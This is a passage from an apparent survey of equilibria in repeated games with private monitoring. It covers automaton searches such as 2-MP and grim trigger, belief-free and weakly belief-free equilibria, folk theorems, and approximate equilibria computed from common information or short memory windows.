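| Always defect | 0 | None |
| Grim trigger | 5.31 | None |
| Tit-for-tat | 6.91 | Always cooperate, 8.38 |
| 2-MP | 8.33 | None |
| 1-MP | 9.06 | Always defect, 10.58 |

2-MP recovers about two-thirds of what grim trigger loses to errors. With q fixed at 0.01, Iwasaki and colleagues found that 2-MP earned more than both grim trigger and 3-MP regardless of signal accuracy. A longer punishment works over a wider range of signals but earns less.

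When q is near zero, 2-MP is an equilibrium for 0.82 ≤ p < 1. Below that range, defecting in the first round no longer lowers a player's payoff. At p = 0.82, both players see b 18 per cent of the time even when both cooperate, so punishment is common anyway. Cooperating is then worth 7.184 and defecting once is worth 7.183, a difference small enough that rounding can hide it.

At q = 0.04 the range shrinks to p between 0.86 and 0.91, and above that q, 2-MP soon fails. When signals are accurate, 2-MP still tolerates weaker correlation than grim trigger does. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.04, a player who sees b in the first round believes with probability 2/3 that the other is still cooperating. Under grim trigger, punishing is worthwhile only if this belief is below 0.24, since a player who starts punishing alone permanently ends cooperation. Under 2-MP, punishing is worthwhile up to a belief of about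 0.78, because a player who starts alone loses little: the other soon joins in, and both then stop together. At p = 0.91 the belief after a bad first signal rises to 0.8, which exceeds the limit of about 0.77, so 2-MP fails.

### The exhaustive search

To see whether other small automata do better, Iwasaki and colleagues ran the check on every automaton with at most three states. Each of the three states has two possible actions, and each of the six state-signal pairs has three possible successors, so there are 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 automata. Many differ only in how their states are labeled, or contain states the player never reaches.

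After removing duplicates, they found eleven that were equilibria over a "reasonably wide range of signal parameters", which the paper does not define further. According to the short conference version by Iwasaki and colleagues, 2-MP was the only one of the eleven more efficient than grim trigger.

The search checks for all deviations, but it considers only pure strategies in which both players use the same automaton and start in a known state. Players might earn more with a larger automaton, by randomising, or by starting from a correlation device. But if 2-MP passes the check, no opponent, however sophisticated, can earn more against it than 2-MP earns against itself. Iwasaki and colleagues contrast this with tournaments of programs playing noisy prisoner's dilemmas, which show only which entrant did best against the others.

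Nishinoue, Igarashi and Iwasaki (2020), in *私的観測下の繰り返し囚人のジレンマにおける協力のダイナミクス*, later counted 26 distinct automata with one or two states. Under nearly perfect monitoring, only four are ever equilibria: constant defection, grim trigger, 1-MP, and 1-MP started in the punishing state. Which of the four are equilibria depends on the payoffs. Let x be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and y the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are 1 in the running example. At p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, 1-MP is an equilibrium if x is below about 0.75, and grim trigger is one if y is above about 0.15.

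Nishinoue and colleagues then simulated a large population in which successful strategies spread and a few players switch strategies at random. For low x and y, 1-MP took over almost completely, with a cooperation rate of about 0.93. In the region where grim trigger took over, the rate was about 0.68. When x was moderate and larger than y, no single strategy took over. Tit-for-tat, though never an equilibrium under these signals, was sometimes the most common strategy in a mixture with grim trigger and others. In 2022 Koike and Sawa searched the automata with at most two states for ones that are evolutionarily stable under private signals, and found four types.

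### When the signals are almost public

The ranking changes if the players nearly always see the same letter. Iwasaki and colleagues repeated the search for that case and found that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium as long as q, the chance that a given player alone sees the wrong letter, is below about 0.07. It is also the most efficient equilibrium among automata with up to three states. Grim trigger can still be an equilibrium, but k-MP cannot.

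The reason is that the type of monitoring affects whether the players return to the same state after their states differ. Suppose one player is cooperating and the other is defecting. Under nearly perfect monitoring, the cooperator sees b and the defector sees g. Tit-for-tat then makes them swap roles, while 1-MP makes both punish. Under almost-public monitoring, both probably see b, so tit-for-tat makes both punish and 1-MP makes them swap. Each machine therefore coordinates the players well under one type of monitoring and badly under the other, even if the signals are wrong equally often.

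Phelan and Skrzypacz had found tit-for-tat equilibria in their partnership game for a few sets of parameters. The solver made it possible to map the whole region where tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Iwasaki and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which returns to cooperation only after two good signals. It is an equilibrium only for q up to about 0.05, and it earns less than tit-for-tat.

### A reset signal

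Players can cooperate better if they share a signal unrelated to the game. Suppose that each player may notice such a signal before each round, and that if one notices it, the other nearly always does too. Under GT-s, a player uses grim trigger but returns to R whenever it notices the signal.

A punishing player goes along with this because, if it notices the event, the other player has probably noticed it too and is about to cooperate. Grim trigger is an equilibrium, so cooperating is the best reply to a player who is probably in R. The event lets the players return to cooperation together. It would be useless if each player noticed a different event, since a player who cooperated alone would lose.

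Iwasaki and colleagues give each player a 0.01 chance of being the only one to notice the event. They print 0.88 as the chance that both notice and 0.1 as the chance that neither does, but they describe the event as infrequent, so these two numbers are probably swapped. If both notice it 10 per cent of the time, GT-s earns 7.11 at p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, compared with 5.31 for ordinary grim trigger.

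The shorter punishment in GT-s deters less than grim trigger's, so GT-s needs more accurate signals. It also makes a mistaken punishment less serious, so players are willing to punish on weaker evidence. In the example, the belief below which punishing is worthwhile rises from 0.26 to 0.41, so GT-s remains an equilibrium at higher values of q. For 2-MP, which already recovers from errors, the reset signal raises the average payoff but does not widen the range of q over which it is an equilibrium.

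Ellison used a similar device in 1994, but his signal was public. With a solver, the analyst can check that the device still works when the players occasionally disagree about whether the event took place.

### Checking one-step changes instead

Later papers replaced the full POMDP solution with a test that needs less computation. *How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2015) describes the test, which comes from a 2014 working paper. The test covers only one-shot extensions of the automaton, which take any action now and, after each signal, continue from any of the automaton's states. A two-state automaton with two actions and two signals has 2 × 2² = 8 such extensions, the same candidates that one backup produces.

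For each state, the method finds the set of beliefs at which following the automaton from that state is at least as good as every extension. The automaton passes if, after every history, including those in which the player has deviated, the player's belief is in the set for the automaton's current state. If the sets together cover every possible belief, the player has an optimal plan within the automaton after any history. An equilibrium of this kind is called "resilient" because a player who deviates can always return to one of the automaton's states.

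With this method the 2015 paper gives an exact condition for 1-MP, for signals with p > s > q. The discount factor must satisfy both

δ ≥ [(p − s + X)x + (p − s − X)y] / [2(p − s)X], where X = p + q − √((q − s)² + 4pq), and

δ ≥ [Y + √(Y² + 4(p − s)(s − q)x)] / [2(p − s)(s − q)], where Y = −p + qy + (1 + x)s.

The first inequality applies to a player who has defected many times in a row and seen b each time. As the signals become perfect, it reduces to δ ≥ x, which is why 1-MP fails in the running example. The second inequality ensures that a player cannot gain by defecting in the first round.

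A player who follows 1-MP never produces the history behind the first inequality, because it cooperates after defecting and seeing b. So the resilient test is stricter than the 2012 one. With x = 0.7, y = 1, p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, the second inequality requires a discount factor of at least 0.78, and the first requires 0.95. At 0.9, 1-MP is a best reply to itself from the start, worth 9.46, and the 2012 program would accept it. But a player who had kept defecting and seeing b would believe with probability of about 0.915 that the other was in R. Its best plan would then be to defect once more and punish regardless of what it saw, which neither state of the automaton prescribes. The gain is only about 0.004. Whether 1-MP counts as an equilibrium at these numbers thus depends on whether the automaton must itself describe play after a player's own deviations.

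### Competing in two markets

The 2015 paper applies the test to two firms that meet in two markets at once. Each market is a prisoner's dilemma with nearly perfect private signals that are independent across markets. The temptation is much smaller than in the running example, with x = y = 0.12, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A simple benchmark is to play 1-MP separately in each market. To find something better, Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues tested all 4,096 automata with two states. With three states there would be 34,012,224, which they called intractable. The best of the two-state equilibria that held over a reasonably wide range of signals was a strategy they named "locally cautioning":

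- In state R, cooperate in both markets. Move to P only after a bad signal in both.
- In state P, cooperate in market A and defect in market B. Return to R after a good signal in A, whatever happens in B.

At p = 0.7 and q = 0.04, this strategy earns an average of 0.96 per market, where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. A harsher variant that defects in both markets earns 0.92, and separate 1-MP earns 0.74. Each signal is wrong 26 per cent of the time, so separate 1-MP often punishes by mistake, whereas both signals are wrong at the same time only 7 per cent of the time.

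Noisy signals deter a firm from defecting in only one market. With perfect signals it could do so for ever without punishment, and the strategy would not be an equilibrium. With noise, a firm that defects in market B raises the chance that its rival sees two bad signals from 7 to 19 per cent, because the rival's signal from market A may be wrong. The firm gains 0.12 today but expects to lose about 0.13, after discounting, in the next period alone. Signals that are too accurate therefore undermine the strategy. With q near zero, it is an equilibrium for p between 0.65 and 0.82, but not above.

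The result depends on the temptation being small enough that a brief punishment in one market can offset it. Separate 1-MP is also more robust, since it is an equilibrium wherever the new strategy is. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues argue that larger automata would not do better, because an extra cooperative state invites exploitation and an extra punishing state lowers payoffs. They tried some three-state extensions, but their argument is informal and they do not provide the full search.

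### Searching beyond small automata

The number of automata grows so fast that complete searches stop at two or three states. *Equilibrium Search Program of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Yamamoto, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2014) adds an evolutionary search to the checking program. Such a search can reach larger automata, but it can't prove that no better equilibrium exists. Any equilibrium it finds is as well certified as one from an exhaustive search, since the same program checks it.

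Reinforcement learning can also generate candidate equilibria. In *Policy Gradients in Prisoner's Dilemma with Noisy Observations*, Sakamoto, Abe and Iwasaki asked whether it could substitute for an exact equilibrium solver. Their method adds random mutation to a policy-gradient learner, and it reliably learned 1-MP in their experiments. The method doesn't certify that its output is an equilibrium, but the output is a small automaton, so a POMDP solver can check it.

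All of these methods still require a player's beliefs to stay in the right region after every relevant history, which makes the equilibria sensitive to the signal probabilities. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) continued the multimarket research with strategies under which a player's best reply does not depend on its belief about its opponent.

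## Equilibria designed so that beliefs matter less

Economists have also built equilibria that they can verify by hand. In some, a player's belief stays simple enough to track through every history. In others, the player's best action does not depend on its belief.

### Trigger strategies that follow the belief

The randomised start, in which each player chooses by chance between grim trigger and constant defection, comes from *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997). The hardest history to check is a run of good signals followed by a bad one. Sekiguchi (2000) explains why punishing is right there. The bad signal may be the only error so far, in which case the other player is still cooperating, or the other player may have received a false bad signal one round earlier and just begun to punish. Each explanation needs exactly one error, and the two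 are equally likely if the signals treat the players alike. In every other explanation the other player is defecting, so the probability that it is still cooperating is at most 1/2. Punishing is therefore right if the probability of cooperation at which a player is indifferent between punishing and cooperating is above 1/2.

Bhaskar and Obara turned this into a strategy that depends only on the belief. A player cooperates if its belief that the other is still cooperating is above the crossing point, defects if it is below, and randomises if they are equal. The rule also applies after the player's own deviations, where the grim-trigger automaton sometimes gives the wrong action. Bhaskar and Obara prove that the strategy is a sequential equilibrium if q and s are both below 1/6 and the crossing point lies between 1/2 and the belief reached after a long run of good signals. In the noisy prisoner's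 dilemma with independent errors of 1/6, the crossing point is 0.625 and the long-run belief is 0.792, so the condition holds.

Suppose instead that signals are wrong 1 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.52. The crossing point is then 0.962, so each player starts with grim trigger 96 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is 0.93 per round. At a discount factor of 0.9 the crossing point falls to 0.13, which is too low for a bad signal to trigger punishment. Bhaskar and Obara solve this with a public random draw that restarts the game with probability 1 − 0.52/0.9, or 42 per cent, after each round. Players then weigh future rounds of the current game as if their discount factor were 0.52, and their average payoff is still 0.93 per round.

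With this device, payoffs approach those of full cooperation as errors become rarer. Sekiguchi points out that this is weaker than a standard folk theorem, which fixes the game and varies only the players' patience, because here the signals must also become more accurate.

### Making the other player indifferent

*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely, 2000; published with Juuso Välimäki in 2002) constructs equilibria in which each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. Neither player therefore needs beliefs to choose a best response. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) gives a version that fits the noisy prisoner's dilemma exactly.

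Let e = q + s be the probability that a player's signal is wrong. Suppose player 2 always cooperates after g, and after b defects with probability β. If player 1 defects in some round instead of cooperating:

- it gains 1 at once, whatever player 2 is doing in that round;
- it raises the probability that player 2 sees b from e to 1 − e, and so raises the probability that player 2 defects in the next round by (1 − 2e)β;
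- each defection by player 2 costs player 1 a payoff of 2, whatever player 1 does in that round.

Player 2 remembers only its latest signal, so there are no further effects. Player 1 is indifferent when the gain equals the discounted loss:

1 = 2δ(1 − 2e)β, or β = 1 / [2δ(1 − 2e)].

With δ = 0.9 and e = 1/6, β is 5/6. Ordinary tit-for-tat punishes every bad signal, so player 1 gains 1.2 by cooperating and gives up 1. If player 2 instead ignores one bad signal in six on average, the gain falls to exactly 1. Player 1's belief does not appear in the equation, so player 1 is indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever it thinks player 2 has seen. If player 1 uses the same rule, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

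Starting from cooperation, each player expects 7.5. Player 1 would also earn 7.5 by always cooperating, always defecting or playing grim trigger. Grim trigger against itself earns only 3.06.

Only the accuracy of each signal matters, not the correlation between the players' errors. With p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08, e is 0.09, β is 0.68 and each player earns 8.90, more than the 8.33 from 2-MP, the most efficient equilibrium found among small automata that never randomise.

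The average payoff per round is 1 − e/(1 − 2e). This does not depend on δ, so more patient players lose just as much to errors. At e = 1/6 the average is 0.75. The linear programs in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) also give 0.75 as the most a player can earn if both players are indifferent in every round.

The simple formula requires that defecting gain a player the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. Suppose instead that defecting gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Player 2's response to b must then also depend on its own last action. At e = 0.09, player 2 should defect with probability 0.33 if it has just cooperated and 0.66 if it has just defected. The heavier punishment offsets player 1's larger gain from defecting against a defector. Each player earns 9.45.

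### Belief-free equilibria and their limits

Ely and colleagues call a pair of strategies belief-free if, after every pair of private histories, each player's continuation strategy is a best reply to the other's. A player would therefore gain nothing by secretly learning everything the other had seen, though that information is valuable against grim trigger. This lets a verifier treat the opponent's automaton state as visible and, for each state, compare the prescribed actions with the alternatives, as it would under perfect monitoring.

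A belief-free equilibrium allows each of the two players a set of optimal actions in each round. Ely and colleagues call this pair of sets a regime. Any strategy that uses only these actions is a best reply, so the players can take their strategies from different belief-free equilibria with the same regimes and still be in equilibrium. Players in zero-sum games can also combine strategies from different equilibria.

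Changing the regime from round to round makes unequal payoffs possible. Suppose the target average payoffs are 1.5 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, which result if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects in alternate rounds. Player 1 can then punish only in the other rounds, and must punish two of player 2's actions in each. The two punishment probabilities add up to slightly more than 1, so this plan is impossible. Olszewski instead lets player 1 defect freely in m of every 2m + 1 rounds, which leaves just enough room for punishment. The payoffs approach 1.5 and 0 as m grows, players become more patient and errors vanish. Constructions of this kind reach every feasible payoff in the prisoner's dilemma that gives each player at least 0.

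In most other games, keeping a player indifferent lowers payoffs more than it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In Olszewski's example, two players want to choose the same place. Player 1 receives 2 and player 2 receives 1 if both choose B, the reverse if both choose O, and both receive nothing otherwise. If player 2 chooses B with probability y, player 1 gets 2y from B and 1 − y from O. To keep player 1 indifferent between B and O at its highest possible payoff, player 2 must penalise the better action later, so player 1 cannot average more than the smaller of 2y and 1 − y. This is at most 2/3, when y = 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worse action against a cooperator is to cooperate, which already gives 1, so there is no such loss.

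As a result, every belief-free payoff in this game is an average of the payoffs from its three one-shot equilibria, even when signals are almost perfect. Ely and colleagues conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is an exception and that belief-free strategies do not give a folk theorem for most games.

### Beliefs about the latest signal only

Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibria relax the condition. A player needs to estimate the others' latest signals but does not need to know the rest of their histories. For strategies that depend only on a player's last action and signal, Kandori defines a reduced game whose payoffs are what the players would earn over the rest of the game after each pair of current actions. The strategies form a weakly belief-free equilibrium if, after every history, the players' choices, guided by their private signals, are a correlated equilibrium of the reduced game.

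The strategy 1-MP, which cooperates after g and defects after b, but reverses this response after its own defection, can pass the test. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, with p = 0.9, q = 0.01, s = 0.08 and δ = 0.9. If both players use 1-MP from the next round on, the row player's payoffs in the reduced game are:

| | Other cooperates now | Other defects now |
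|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 9.01 | 6.27 |
| Defect now | 8.77 | 8.01 |

Cooperating is better if the other player will cooperate with probability above 0.880. Suppose the player has just cooperated and seen g. If the other also cooperated, it probably saw g too and will cooperate again with probability 0.989. If the other defected, the player's signal was wrong, so the other's probably was too, and it will cooperate with probability 0.889. Both numbers are above 0.880, so cooperating is better whatever the player believes about the other's last action. The same two numbers apply after defecting and seeing b. When 1-MP prescribes defection, the probability that the other will cooperate is at most 0.111.

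These comparisons prove that 1-MP is a sequential equilibrium, so there is no need to track beliefs over long histories. Unlike a belief-free equilibrium, it gives each player a definite reason to take the prescribed action. It earns 9.01 in this game, less than the belief-free equilibrium's 9.45. However, Kandori constructs a different prisoner's dilemma in which a weakly belief-free equilibrium outperforms the belief-free ones. The method depends on correlated errors in this example. With independent errors, a player who knew that the other had cooperated would learn nothing from its own signal.

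### What the folk theorems prove

*The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) extends the result beyond the prisoner's dilemma to finite games with any number of players, provided that the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The players need neither communication nor a public random draw. They divide the game into blocks of several rounds. Beliefs do not matter at the start of each block, but the players use them to coordinate within it. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) proves a version for almost-public signals, using strategies with bounded memory.

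When signals are noisy, a player can judge the other player's behavior more accurately by reviewing many rounds together. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) gives an example in which a good signal has probability 0.6 if the other player cooperates and 0.3 if it defects. A single signal is weak evidence, but over 365 rounds constant cooperation produces about 219 good signals and constant defection about 110, and chance rarely shifts either total by more than 30.

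Matsushima used such reviews for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals. Because the signals are independent, a player under review cannot tell how the review is going. With correlated signals, a player might infer that it had already earned more than enough good signals, and stop cooperating. In Sugaya's solution, the players coordinate between rounds of review by announcing what they will do next. He shows that in games without communication, they can send these messages through their actions.

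A folk theorem fixes the target payoffs and proves that an equilibrium delivers them for every discount factor above some limit. It does not establish whether 0.9 is above that limit, and equilibria that use reviews suggest that 0.9 may be far below it. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff 365 rounds away has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a punishment after a review that far away would deter nothing. The discount factor would have to be at least 0.9997 for the payoff to keep nine-tenths of its weight.

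Some results do apply at a fixed discount factor. Ely and colleagues give a procedure for two-player games that starts with all feasible payoffs and repeatedly discards those that belief-free play cannot support. It finds every belief-free payoff for a given random choice of regimes, but misses other equilibria. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives an upper bound on the strength of players' incentives from the discount factor, the precision of the signals and the variance of payoffs during play. Such a bound can be used to rule out cooperation without examining any particular strategy.

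### Talking restores a shared record

If players can send public messages, they can create the public history that is missing when signals are private. Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved folk theorems for games with such communication in 1998. Players report their private signals, sometimes after a delay, and base later play on the reports. Everyone then knows the state of everyone else's strategy, and the recursive methods for public signals apply.

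It is hard to get players to report their signals truthfully, because nobody else saw them. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) describes the usual solution, in which players strictly prefer the right actions but are indifferent between reporting truthfully and lying. A designer can create this indifference by letting a player's report affect the others' future payoffs but not that player's own. With only two players, a suspicious pair of reports may not reveal who lied. Sugaya's equilibrium then punishes both players by having them play the one-shot equilibrium for many periods.

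McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2025) study uniformly strict communication equilibria. Economists are still interested in equilibria without messages partly because, as Kandori notes, antitrust law forbids firms to communicate about collusion.

### Indifference is fragile

Belief-free strategies need exactly the right probabilities. In the example with β = 5/6, suppose the discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9. A player who cooperates gives up 1 now for a future benefit of 0.989, so it is best to defect in every round. At 0.91 the benefit is 1.011, so it is best to always cooperate. In both cases the gain from deviating is only about 0.01 per round, so the strategies remain an approximate equilibrium. But *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if strategies must be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once, players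 in the prisoner's dilemma with private, independent signals must defect in every round.

Heller objects that these equilibria also fail when a few opponents behave differently. Suppose the members of a large population meet in pairs and all use the rule with β = 5/6, and then a small group switches to constant defection. Defectors earn 7.5 against the original players, the same as the original players earn against each other. Defectors earn 0 against each other, while original players earn −3.75 against defectors. Defectors therefore earn more than the original players whatever their share of the population. If strategies that earn more spread, defectors take over, and constant defection is then stable.

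Heller proves that this holds more generally. In the prisoner's dilemma and many similar games, the only belief-free equilibria that survive repeated invasions of this kind are those that play a one-shot equilibrium in every round. The belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara also fail this test. He chose a weak criterion because stricter ones would also reject the mixed equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, which is a reasonable prediction of average behaviour.

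Several kinds of equilibria avoid the problem. Strict equilibria, including Kandori's weakly belief-free ones and some with short memory under almost-public signals, resist small invasions. Equilibria with communication survive them because lying brings no advantage, even against other liars. None of these covers independent private signals without messages, where Heller leaves open whether stable cooperation is possible. However, Heller cites a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the signal probabilities.

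Laboratory evidence gives little support to belief-free play. The formula for β implies that players should punish less often as signals become more accurate. At δ = 0.9, β falls from 0.83 when signals are wrong one time in six to 0.57 when they are wrong 1 per cent of the time. But in an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama that Heller cites, people retaliated more severely when signals were more accurate.

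A belief-free equilibrium gives agents that keep learning no incentive to stay in it. All strategies earn 7.5 against the rule with β = 5/6, so a best-reply algorithm may return constant defection, and the best reply to that is also constant defection. A learner that adjusts its probabilities gradually has the same problem. If player 2 drifts from 5/6 to 0.8, player 1 does better to defect. But while player 1 still follows the original rule, player 2's payoff is the same at either probability, so player 2 has no incentive to return to 5/6. Exploitability is zero at the exact equilibrium, so testing it there would not reveal this problem. Under a strict equilibrium such as 1-MP in the example above, small changes in one player's strategy leave the other's best reply unchanged.

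## Approximate equilibria from shared information and short memory

In games with general payoffs, two main approaches keep players' beliefs about one another manageable. Players can plan from the information they all share, or they can act only on their most recent signals. The resulting equilibria are often approximate, and some hold only against deviations that use equally short memory.

### Planning from common information

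Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, divide what each player knows into common information, which everyone has, and private information. They imagine that each player has a planner who sees only the common information. The planner chooses a rule, called a prescription, that gives an action for each piece of private information the player might hold.

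For example, suppose two firms see each other's prices every month, but each keeps its own costs secret. Costs are high or low, and a firm can charge one of two prices. Each firm's planner has four possible rules, such as "charge the high price if costs are high, and the low price otherwise". Both planners see the same price history, so they have the same information, and every equilibrium between them gives an equilibrium of the original game. In a team, one planner can choose everyone's rules, and Garrido-Merchán classifies that version as an exact reduction to a POMDP.

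The planners summarise the common information c in a public belief, which is the probability

π(s, p₁, p₂) = Pr(s, p₁, p₂ | c)

of each combination of hidden state s and private information p₁ and p₂. This resembles the occupancy state used in zero-sum games, except that it takes account of what the players have actually learned in common.

The planners can now work backwards. For each public belief in the last period, they find an equilibrium of a one-period game in which each player's action depends on its private information, and record each player's expected payoff. They then do the same one period earlier, adding the recorded payoffs for the public belief that follows. They therefore solve a series of one-period problems instead of searching over strategies for the whole game.

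### When public beliefs do not depend on strategies

The backward calculation works only if the planners know how today's public belief will change, which in general depends on the prescriptions in use. If a firm's costs persist from month to month, a low price may be a sign of low costs, but how strong a sign depends on the firm's pricing rule. A firm could also secretly depart from its rule, leaving its rival with a wrong belief. Nayyar and colleagues therefore assume that, after any common history, the public belief does not depend on the players' strategies.

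The assumption holds for the two firms if costs are drawn afresh each month, because the firms then can't infer anything about this month's costs from last month's price. It also holds if players share everything except their latest signals. It generally fails if they share information with a longer delay. One exception is a game in which only one player's actions affect the state and that player has no private information. The assumption then holds however late that player receives the other player's signals.

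The noisy prisoner's dilemma violates the assumption. The players have no common information except the round number, so the public belief covers both of their private records. When signal errors are strongly correlated (p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08), player 2 sees b in round one with probability 0.09 if both players' strategies begin with cooperation, and 0.91 if both begin with defection. The planners therefore cannot solve round two without knowing the round-one strategies, which a backward calculation has not yet computed.

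Disclosure helps only if it is immediate. If the players truthfully reported their actions and signals at the end of every round, monitoring would be perfect. If they reported one round late, each would know everything about round one at the start of round three, but the probability that player 2 saw b in round two would still be 0.09 or 0.91, depending on the strategies.

Even where the assumption holds, the method finds only equilibria in which common information affects play solely through the public belief. In an infinitely repeated game with visible actions, that belief never changes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method would find constant defection but miss grim trigger, which responds to past actions that no longer affect payoffs directly.

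### Keeping only the last few signals

In an endless game, the public belief can take infinitely many values, and the prescriptions must cover ever longer private records. Sang and Maheshwari define a truncated game whose state is a window of the last ℓ pieces of common information, and whose prescriptions map a player's last ℓ pieces of private information to an action. This recent information doesn't determine what the players believed before the window began, so the truncated game starts every window from the same arbitrary belief. It has finitely many states and actions, so it has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one.

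The strategies from this equilibrium form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, even against a player who remembers everything. The proof assumes that public beliefs do not depend on strategies and that old information fades. Three quantities measure how much the window leaves out:

- f(ℓ) is the largest error in the public belief;
- fᵢ(ℓ) is the largest error in player i's private belief;
- g(ℓ) is the largest error in predicting new common information when the players' private records are cut to the window.

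Each error is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event, and each must shrink to zero as ℓ grows. If r is the largest size of a payoff in one period, the players' possible gain from deviating is at most

ε(ℓ) = [2r / (1 − δ)²] × [4f(ℓ) + fᵢ(ℓ) + 4δg(ℓ)],

with fᵢ taken for the player with the largest error. The proof first bounds what a player loses by replying with a window strategy instead of its full memory. It then bounds the difference between a strategy's value in the truncated game and its value in the real one. One factor of 1/(1 − δ) appears because errors recur in every period. The other appears because each wrong prediction can affect the value of the whole remaining game.

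For payoffs bounded by 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first bracket is 2/0.01 = 200. If f and fᵢ both equal αˡ (α to the power ℓ) and g is zero, the bound is 1,000αˡ. Total payoffs lie between −10 and 10, so no player can gain more than 20, and the bound is informative only when it is below 20. Guaranteeing a gain of at most 0.1, or 1 per cent of the highest total payoff, requires belief errors of at most 0.0001.

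| Forgetting rate α | Window for a bound below 20 | Window for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 88 |

If each period adds one of four pieces of common information, a window of 14 periods gives 268 million states. The number of prescriptions grows even faster. With two actions and two possible pieces of private information per period, a player has 2^16 = 65,536 prescriptions for a window of four periods, and the exponent doubles with each further period.

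Sang and Maheshwari give a class of games that meets their conditions. One player's actions drive a hidden global state, all players see the same noisy signal of it, and the other players privately observe local states that are drawn afresh each period. For these games, α is the influence of the current global state on the next one, multiplied by the largest ratio between a signal's probabilities in different states. Suppose the global state is good or bad and stays the same with probability 0.7, so its influence is 0.4. If the signal is right 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and α is 0.6. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and α is 1.6, so the condition fails. Forgetting in this sense requires a state that changes quickly and signals that are not too informative.

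The noisy prisoner's dilemma fails here too. Suppose the opponent uses grim trigger, errors are strongly correlated, and a player cooperates throughout. If the player has seen three good signals since the start of the game, it believes with probability 0.988 that the opponent is still cooperating. If it saw three bad signals before the three good ones, the probability is 0.015. A longer window doesn't help, because enough bad signals before the window begins always keep the belief near zero.

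When the theorem applies, the true gain from deviating may be well below the bound. Finite-window strategies are automata, so in a small game a POMDP solver can calculate the gain exactly.

### Sharing information between learners

Signals that are too informative for this kind of forgetting can still make old information unnecessary. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) assumes observability, meaning that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different distributions of signals. A player who starts with a wrong belief therefore corrects it after a few signals. The games have a fixed number of periods, and the players share part of their actions and signals, for example after a delay.

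Liu and Zhang compress the common information to a short window and compute an approximate equilibrium by working backwards. Their approximation errors need to be small only on average over the course of play, whereas Sang and Maheshwari's must be small after every history. For several standard ways of sharing information, the computation takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps. A learning version that is not given the rules of the game in advance needs quasi-polynomial time and data.

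The method finds approximate Nash equilibria for teams and two-player zero-sum games, and correlated or coarse correlated equilibria for games with general payoffs. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by ignoring the coordinated plan from the start. Finding a team's best joint plan is harder, and Liu and Zhang do so only under further assumptions about the game.

Liu and Zhang's strategies use the common information during play, so the players must keep sharing information after training ends. The computation the method requires also grows exponentially with the number of players.

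### Learning without communication

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* avoids both the information sharing and the exponential complexity by restricting the game. Each player has its own hidden state, which only its own actions affect, and its signals depend only on that state. The players affect each other only through their payoffs, as when several transmitters compete for a radio channel. A player therefore learns nothing from its signals about what the others have seen, and its old signals matter only for estimating its own state.

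The result has four further conditions:

- In every period, a single potential function tracks each player's gain from changing its own action or state.
- Each new action and signal shrinks the gap between any two beliefs about the hidden state by a factor of at least 1 − ρ.
- Every signal has at least some minimum probability β in every state.
- The strategies that arise during learning visit the situations that a best reply would visit often enough.

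If payoffs per period lie between 0 and 1 and the game lasts H periods, using only the last m signals changes a strategy's value by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹. An exact equilibrium among window strategies is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the full game, with an error of at most twice that bound. With 100 periods and ρ = 0.5, a window of 18 signals brings the error below 1, when the largest possible payoff is 100. As in Sang and Maheshwari's theorem, the guarantee covers deviations that use the full history.

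In each round of learning, every player holds its strategy fixed for many plays, sometimes acting at random to explore. It estimates from its own records how its window changes and what each action earns, then moves its strategy a small step towards the action that looks best. The small steps prevent cycling. With high probability, at least one of the strategy sets produced along the way is an approximate equilibrium, but the theorem does not identify which one, so an analyst would still have to test them.

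The amount of data is quasi-polynomial and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players, but it is very large. With two actions, β = 0.1 and a target error of 0.1, each extra period in the window multiplies the number of plays in the theorem by 40,000. In simulations of a transmission game and a cooperative navigation task, the algorithm converged, and longer windows gave better approximations.

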